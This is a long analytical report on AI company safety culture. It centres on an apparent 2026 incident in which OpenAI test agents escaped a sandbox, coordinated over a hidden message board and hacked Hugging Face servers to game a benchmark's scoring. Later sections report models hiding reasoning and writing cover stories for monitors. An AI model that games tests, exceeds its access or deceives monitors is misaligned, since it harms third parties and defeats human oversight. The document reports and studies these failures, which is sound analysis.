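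After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to develop systems that detect abusive content. It also publishes safety results more readily than it did in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) has a section on child safety. But Grok 4.6 produces only text, so we can learn little from those results about the company's image tools.

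## OpenAI's escaped test agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The failure was in the test's safeguards, not in a product OpenAI sold. A research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the damage. The other model was a version of the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

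The case is still relevant to how pressure and culture cause defects, because an AI company finds most defects by testing, and how carefully it runs its tests affects every product it sells. The case also helps separate the effects of culture from those of deadlines, since a model with no planned release has no launch date.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, meaning each copy used a computer to work through a task by itself. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because they would have kept the test from measuring what the models could do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

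Both barriers failed. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

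OpenAI described the harm in a technical report published on the same day in August. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied login details, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another company. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

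Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

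The agents were trying to cheat on the test when they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack another company. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked the company mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The attack didn't help them, because the scoring was simpler than they believed.

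The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Dropping every unsolved task would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat. But some of those tasks may be very hard but possible, and OpenAI would need to know whether a new model could do them.

### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack:

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
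|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking tests and advised that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and taken control of it | Staff shut the service down, repaired it, and resumed the tests on 7 July |

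OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for 27 June than for the other dates, because the staff who responded that day already had enough information to see that the isolation had failed. They had correctly worked out that agents were passing messages and getting into parts of the network beyond their own test.

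The report gives no reason for their advice. One possibility is that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so an alert that would have caused alarm elsewhere looked like a test going to plan. Another is that agents had been reaching the internet for a month without obvious consequences, and the lapse had begun to seem normal, as foam strikes did at NASA. But the lapse had come close to causing harm on 26 May, when agents misused other people's Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI says that incident was unrelated to the July attack.

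Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call staff knew of it on 27 June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July repaired the service without knowing that agents had been using it to work together. Nobody seems to have hidden this from them, so it looks like structural secrecy.

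OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had found a different flaw and were back on the internet. AECL had made a similar mistake when it corrected the Therac-25 one bug at a time. OpenAI now says that each protection needs to be backed up by others that work independently.

### Who was watching the tests

Before the attack, OpenAI had AI tools that read an agent's written reasoning and flagged signs of misconduct, but it used them mostly on agents that wrote code for its staff and much less on research. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

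That estimate is a little generous, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying this attack. However, catching these agents would not have required a very sophisticated monitor, since one of them wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse than the missing filters. OpenAI had to switch off the filters to measure what its models could do, but it could have read the agents' reasoning without affecting the results. Monitoring uses computing power, and OpenAI says it now devotes much more computing power to it. It is plausible that managers left research unmonitored to save computing power for training, but nobody has published evidence of this. If they did, that would count as production pressure, applied through the computing budget.

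OpenAI also left out the standing instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds. When later experiments added these instructions and the software that normally surrounds its products to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. OpenAI could perhaps have kept the instructions and removed only the filters, but the test might then have underestimated what the models could do for a determined criminal.

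It also seems to have been unclear who was responsible for stopping a test, since OpenAI promises in its report to specify which teams must take part in a response and to clarify who may pause or end a test.

Under the same plan, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. Staff knew that the alert on 27 June was genuine. If the new rule had applied to it, they would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack.

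### What the reports say about haste

No published document links the failure to a deadline. OpenAI's report attributes the failure to training that had rewarded agents for cheating, unknown software flaws, tasks that may have been impossible, and weak monitoring. It describes the tests as routine. The main model was not for sale, so a halt on 27 June would not have put a launch date at risk.

This does not rule out haste. OpenAI was also preparing its next commercial model, Astra, and a research schedule can create pressure even without a launch. The tests restarted only two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, though that would have been reasonable if the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The report does not say who decided to restart the tests or whether anyone objected.

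METR's report can't settle the question, because OpenAI had asked for a narrower inquiry. The three researchers spent six days at the company and concentrated on the week of the attack. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

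METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is a reason to trust METR's candour, but it also shows the limits of an inquiry that depends on a company's invitation.

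The result is good evidence about the technology but almost none about its managers. The NTSB's inquiry into Uber covered both. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could look for documents showing whether culture or deadline pressure played a part, such as a rejected request to monitor research tests, or a message from early July asking for more time before the tests resumed.

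California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. KQED reported that this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law exempts the kind of test OpenAI was running.

### California's lawsuit

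California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own policies, and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

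No court has tested these allegations, which the state makes on "information and belief". Some match OpenAI's own report, including those about the missed signs and the decision to resume testing. Others go further, such as the allegation, reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own safety framework calls for. If true, this would be more damaging than the general charge about culture, because a court can compare a written commitment with what the company did.

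If OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 losses of control, it is probably accurate, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. But the figure is hard to interpret because the introduction to the complaint does not define a loss of control, and the term could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has also reviewed millions of past test and training runs, and a company that searches this thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look.

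Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the attack as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Although an attack on that scale may be rare, it apparently isn't rare for agents to get out of control. If managers knew of even a few dozen earlier cases, they had good reason to expect another.

The claim about culture is weaker. In the introduction to the complaint, the state infers the culture mainly from what OpenAI did, especially its decision to keep testing. That is close to circular reasoning. Overconfident engineers could have made the same decisions without caring about growth. Internal documents could show which explanation is right, but the state says OpenAI has not handed them over. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that it received little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted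 messages to outsiders.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson also pointed to the two published reports and the strengthened safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

Some evidence supports this. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the first person OpenAI hired to work on security, told KQED that the problem is "really difficult" to defend against. But Herbert-Voss also said the problem had been a focus of the job at OpenAI, so the company can't easily claim that nobody there had thought of it.

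Other companies have the same problem, which suggests that OpenAI's culture is not the whole explanation. This doesn't exonerate OpenAI, because all these companies compete with one another and may be taking similar risks for similar reasons. It would be fairer to compare what each company did after its first warning, but outsiders can't do this because companies mostly choose which incidents to disclose.

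The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for a much higher count, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

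### The pauses and the shelved launch

OpenAI has since shown that it can halt its own work. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

OpenAI made a longer stop in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In May, by contrast, testing had continued after staff saw agents reach the internet.

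OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. A shelved launch is usually better evidence of caution than a pause in training, because the company gives up sales and disappoints people who expected the product. How strong the evidence is here depends on what the tests found, since holding back a model over a doubtful result takes more caution than holding back one that plainly failed.

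These decisions are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of California's claim, that OpenAI puts speed first "time and again". But they all came after the attack, so they don't show how the company weighed speed against safety in June.

### New rules for training and testing

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to meet this standard yet.

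Several of the guidelines address the organizational weaknesses that the attack exposed. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists the main ones:

- Several senior managers should review the safety argument, and any one of them should be able to veto the training.
- The managers in charge of the training should answer for its safety in their performance reviews.
- Training should pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

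The first of these measures puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, where it should have been before both shuttle disasters. The second could help or backfire, because a manager whose pay depends on safety has a reason to prevent incidents but also a reason not to report them, like the developers in Austin's model. The effect will depend on whether OpenAI rewards people for raising problems or only for having none. The automatic pause is the most robust of the three because it works even when the people on duty are busy, tired or inclined to explain away an alert.

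The rules OpenAI announced on 18 November are more detailed. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

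### Changed culture or public pressure

OpenAI published the November rules two days after California sued. The lawsuit may have influenced the timing, but most of the work had begun earlier. In its August report, OpenAI had promised a tool for finding and halting tests across the company. On 9 November, a week before the lawsuit, it introduced one called Control Room, the system behind the rules.

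The September pause is also hard to dismiss as publicity. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced it on 25 September. If so, the company had stopped work five days before telling the public. The pause also began before the state's subpoena of 30 September. But OpenAI was still under outside pressure, since the attack on Hugging Face had been public for two months and a second one would have been very hard to explain.

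Promises alone would be weak evidence. In July, KQED reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that OpenAI and three competitors had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. NASA also rewrote its procedures after the Challenger disaster and later lost Columbia. OpenAI's eleven-day work stoppage in September is stronger evidence than its written promises, because the company gave up working time.

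It is likely that public pressure started the change and that OpenAI's procedures really are different. Whether its culture has changed is still unknown. A good sign would be if staff stopped an important test over an ambiguous alert, found that it was a false alarm, and suffered no harm to their careers. Outsiders would rarely hear of such a case, which is one reason the public record makes companies' cultures look worse than they are. It also means that OpenAI's critics and defenders are both judging mainly from the incidents that became news.

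OpenAI says that competition makes stopping harder. In a post summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. It proposed that all developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards work before exceeding those limits. The proposal would benefit OpenAI commercially, since it would slow its competitors too, but the post is also an unusually direct acknowledgement of production pressure.

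## Warnings from AI company employees, and what happened to them

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says that *The New York Times* published this account and that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives repeated it in a letter to OpenAI in October 2026.

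If the account is accurate, it is the best evidence so far that production pressure contributed to the attack, because employees identified a safeguard that later proved inadequate and executives gave the schedule as their reason for continuing. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its answer to an earlier letter from their group's leader in August. But nobody has published the messages, and the lawmakers' letter doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's account. The research model that caused most of the damage also had no launch date, so the executives may have been thinking of other models.

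Few public warnings from AI company employees are this specific. Most are about a company's priorities or the general danger of advanced AI, so they are much weaker evidence of why a particular product failed.

### Disputes over priorities

Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, until May 2024, so he was well placed to judge how the company divided its resources. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which OpenAI's records could confirm or refute. However, the team worked on controlling future systems, and Leike did not describe a fault in GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced the same week.

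By late August at least eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Counting every departure as dissent overstates how much there was. Schulman, for example, said he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research. He and Leike both joined Anthropic, a competitor that advertises its caution. People might make that move because they sincerely worry about OpenAI or because they got a better offer.

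Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026 over advertising. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships, and she argued that selling advertisements alongside these conversations would give OpenAI a reason to influence its users' behaviour, ABC15 reported. This is plausible, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to flatter people by rewarding it for their approval. However, Hitzig was predicting the effect of the incentive and did not report that it had already occurred.

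### General fears

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. In January 2025 he announced that he had left and called the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). His later count of how often ChatGPT flattered Allan Brooks is much better evidence of a defect than his warning, because it describes what a product did.

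Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in his February 2026 resignation letter that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did write that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, which could refer to commercial pressure or to the ordinary frustrations of working in any organization.

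The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. The quoted passages are about where the technology is heading and do not identify a failed safeguard.

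These employees may be right about the danger, and some had seen systems that outsiders hadn't. But among thousands of employees, a few will probably think their company is reckless even if it is careful. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content. That isn't good evidence of safety either, because discontented employees tend to leave.

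### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, "Right to Warn", that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

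The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

The letter did not name a defective product, but one signatory made a specific claim elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Nobody has linked the test to any harm, so the episode is evidence only of a breach of procedure.

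### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios about the companies' unreleased models. They said the models were very hard to contain in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these systems.

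Unlike most of the earlier warnings, these describe defects. They could also be checked in principle, because test records would show how often a model's written reasoning conflicted with what it did. But the sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many had seen the tests. Some of the sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

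Employees also said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. So far, the companies have kept the models in question off the market. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said a delay in training a recent model had allowed more time for security, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports that point, since it happened before any release.

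### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is the most developed. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company, where he led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He would have seen what OpenAI was willing to say about its tests and how much time it had to write the reports, but he would have depended on other teams for much of the evidence.

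Robinson set out his argument in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes it at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI works by trial and error. It looks for problems in what it has built and improves its guardrails in response.
2. This method "guarantees periodic failures", because the company often learns of a weakness by suffering the consequences.
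3. The failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. Robinson gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.
4. The industry has only coarse measures of how well its systems match human values, so it can't rely on spotting the worst failures in advance.
5. AI companies therefore need layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, as at a nuclear power plant or a busy airport, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

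He thinks new rules alone will not achieve this, because the problem is also cultural. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in making aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He considered staying to fight for change, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about it. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside.

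The second step is hard to dispute. The third depends on how fast safeguards improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of models can do ten times as much harm per failure, and that the lessons from each generation halve the chance of a failure. Expected harm then grows fivefold with every generation and is 125 times higher after three. To keep it level, the company would have to cut the chance of failure by 90% each time. Robinson's conclusion follows only if safeguards improve too slowly to offset the growth in capability.

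OpenAI's record in 2026 mostly supports him. Agents were back on the internet within days of its repairs in July, and a research model again gained some internet access in September. The September lapse was much less serious, and OpenAI paused its work in response, so the company had learned something, but not enough to prevent a similar failure.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power is less convincing. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they understand the physics, whereas AI developers often discover a new kind of failure only when a model produces it. Aviation also owes much of its safety to investigating past crashes, a form of trial and error. The habits of those industries would transfer more easily, such as reporting near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and giving junior staff the power to stop work. OpenAI could hire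 people who know how to do these things. As Robinson put it, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson's remark about sprinting is first-hand evidence of production pressure, though the quoted passages contain no mention of a test that OpenAI skipped or a defect that resulted. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone.

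OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its research security and monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reports that in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests. This shows that the tests could stop a launch, but not that they were good enough, which was Robinson's main concern.

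### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company once expected AI to leap from solving toy problems to changing the world, so it treated early systems more cautiously than their apparent power warranted. In 2019, for example, it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and it argues that developers can best make each one safe by learning from the one before. thezvi quotes and criticizes this reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

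Some arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the company releases the model to 1% of 500 million users and each has one conversation in the first week, about 50 people will run into the fault that week. In a real case, a weekend of public use revealed that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI's tests had missed.

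The fault has also harmed those 50 people. Gradual release is a good way to find faults when the harm is small, users notice it quickly and the company can withdraw the product. A rude or obviously flattering chatbot meets these conditions, but one that slowly deepens a user's delusions may not, because the user may be pleased with it until the damage is serious. The harm from Grok's image tools was obvious and xAI could have withdrawn them, but the company left them available, so learning about the problem did little good.

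The method also doesn't protect against a failure during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and it assumes that the next model will behave much like the last one. If the Axios report is right that some models hide their reasoning from monitors, a model could behave well during a small release and badly later.

GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, and OpenAI came to regard its caution as excessive. The blog post argues that OpenAI should not treat that caution as silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. The criticism is fair, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that a precaution was foolish. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they took a run of safe flights as proof that the risk had been low.

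Robinson and OpenAI disagree less than their language suggests. A company can release each model to a few users first and still take a year between models. The argument for gradual release supports starting with a few users, but it gives no reason to hurry from one launch to the next, which companies do mostly for commercial reasons.

### Agreements that discouraged criticism

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. If they refused, they risked losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

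Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024, although he had nearly $2 million in equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat would still have worked on anyone who believed it, since few people can afford to risk most of their savings to test it.

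Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, and companies have good reasons for them. A description of how a model escaped from a test could help competitors or attackers. But an outsider would need the same details to judge whether the company had been careless. A cautious employee can therefore say publicly that she is worried but often can't say why, which partly explains why so many of the warnings are vague.

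### Three dismissals in the autumn of 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

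The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later and in separate posts. Each described a different situation:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had invited to study the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.
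- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- **Wang** said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access, and that she had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

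The House Democrats' letter also says that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood had supplied one of METR's three investigators, so some of these chats may have been part of the researchers' work.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. But OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

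Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages would have made it hard for OpenAI to check what the researchers had sent, which is a legitimate worry for a company with valuable secrets. But many people use that setting routinely. All three had posted in September about safety concerns or the need to slow down, but the timing proves little because safety researchers often post about these topics.

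The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators, even if OpenAI was justified. The company has not explained what was and wasn't allowed, so its remaining staff cannot be sure which conversations are safe. Wang said the message to them was that they "could be next, without being told why". This may do OpenAI serious harm, since inquiries like METR's depend on employees who are willing to talk.

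A dispute from January 2026 is just as hard to judge. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. An employer that fired someone for an unrelated reason would also find it difficult to prove that publicly.

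### Legal protection

The law protects some of these warnings but not others. The table lists the main rules in California and the European Union, and the strongest proposal before Congress.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
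| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | People who work on AI for private companies | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law | Government bodies or people inside the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to its own rules from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in the areas covered | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |

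SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sexualized pictures of individual women would not qualify, nor would a chatbot that flatters its users, even if it drove some of them into delusions. Sayidali and colleagues criticize this high threshold. However, the largest developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks, and an employee can report a broken commitment without showing that it poses a catastrophic risk.

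The two OpenAI employees who reportedly complained about monitoring might have qualified for protection this way. They went to executives, which the law allows, but it would protect them only if managing such risks was part of their job. A programmer without that responsibility who noticed the same problem would have to rely on more general employment law, which mostly covers reports of illegal acts.

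SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send employees who use it monthly updates on the developer's investigation. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to groups such as METR, so it probably wouldn't cover the dismissed researchers' contacts with outside evaluators, whatever they shared.

The federal bill would be broader, because it would also protect employees who report dangers that are not catastrophic. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Congress had not passed either version by 20 August. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes weaker whistleblower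 protections.

The EU's whistleblower directive gives employees more help in proving their case. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for its actions. She can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. But the directive covers breaches of law, not dangers in general, and it would be of little practical use to someone fired by an American employer in San Francisco.

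### How much silence reveals

Employees in other industries often report misconduct, but rarely in public. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 *National Business Ethics Survey*, 41% of American workers said they had seen misconduct in the previous year. Of those, 63% had reported it, and 21% of the people who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. The center's earlier study, *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), found that only 18% of people who reported misconduct told anyone outside the company.

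Retaliation is more common in serious cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. These were major scandals in which the companies had a lot to lose, so the figure overstates the risk of retaliation for an ordinary complaint to a manager. It may be a fair guide to the risk for an employee who accuses an AI company of hiding a serious danger.

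These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a known fault is to go unreported. Suppose ten people at a company know about a serious fault, each is as likely to report it as the average worker in the surveys, and they decide independently. Each then has about an 11% chance (0.63 × 0.18) of telling an outsider, so the chance that none of them does is about 30%. If only three people know, it is about 70%. The lack of a public warning is therefore weak evidence that nobody was worried. The lack of an internal report is stronger evidence, because the chance that none of the three would tell a manager is only about 5%.

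The calculation is too simple because colleagues influence one another. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Many feared that others would see them as troublemakers. A whole team can share that fear, or it can stop seeing the problem as worth reporting, as NASA's engineers did before the loss of Columbia.

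The warnings that reach the public also make companies seem to ignore their staff more often than they do. Robbie Miller at Uber and Ed Pierson at Boeing wrote to their own executives first, and the public learned of their messages only after people had died. Similar emails rarely become public when the company never has an accident or a manager fixes the problem.

A company can also affect how much outsiders can learn from its employees' silence. If the dismissals at OpenAI cut each employee's chance of speaking to an outsider from 11% to 3%, the chance that all ten stay silent about a serious fault rises from about 30% to about 74%. OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss the three researchers, but outsiders should now find silence from the rest of its staff less reassuring.

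## Measuring safety culture, in older industries and in AI companies

Public warnings from employees are a poor guide to a company's safety culture, because most stay silent and those who speak may not be typical. Researchers in older industries survey employees about safety and compare their answers with accident records. The answers predict accidents, but only moderately. Outsiders assessing AI companies rely mostly on interviews, published policies and expert grades of those policies.

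### Does safety culture predict accidents?

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined studies of safety climate, the survey measure of safety culture, from workplaces such as hospitals, factories and offshore oil platforms. Across 13 samples covering 421 work groups and organizations, the correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.39. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect one, with fewer accidents wherever the safety climate was better.

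If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 means that a group with a worse climate than average has about a 63% chance of having more accidents than average, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. For individuals the correlation was only −0.14, which makes that chance about 54%. Luck probably explains part of the difference. A careless worker can avoid accidents for years, but luck has less effect on the accident count of a whole group.

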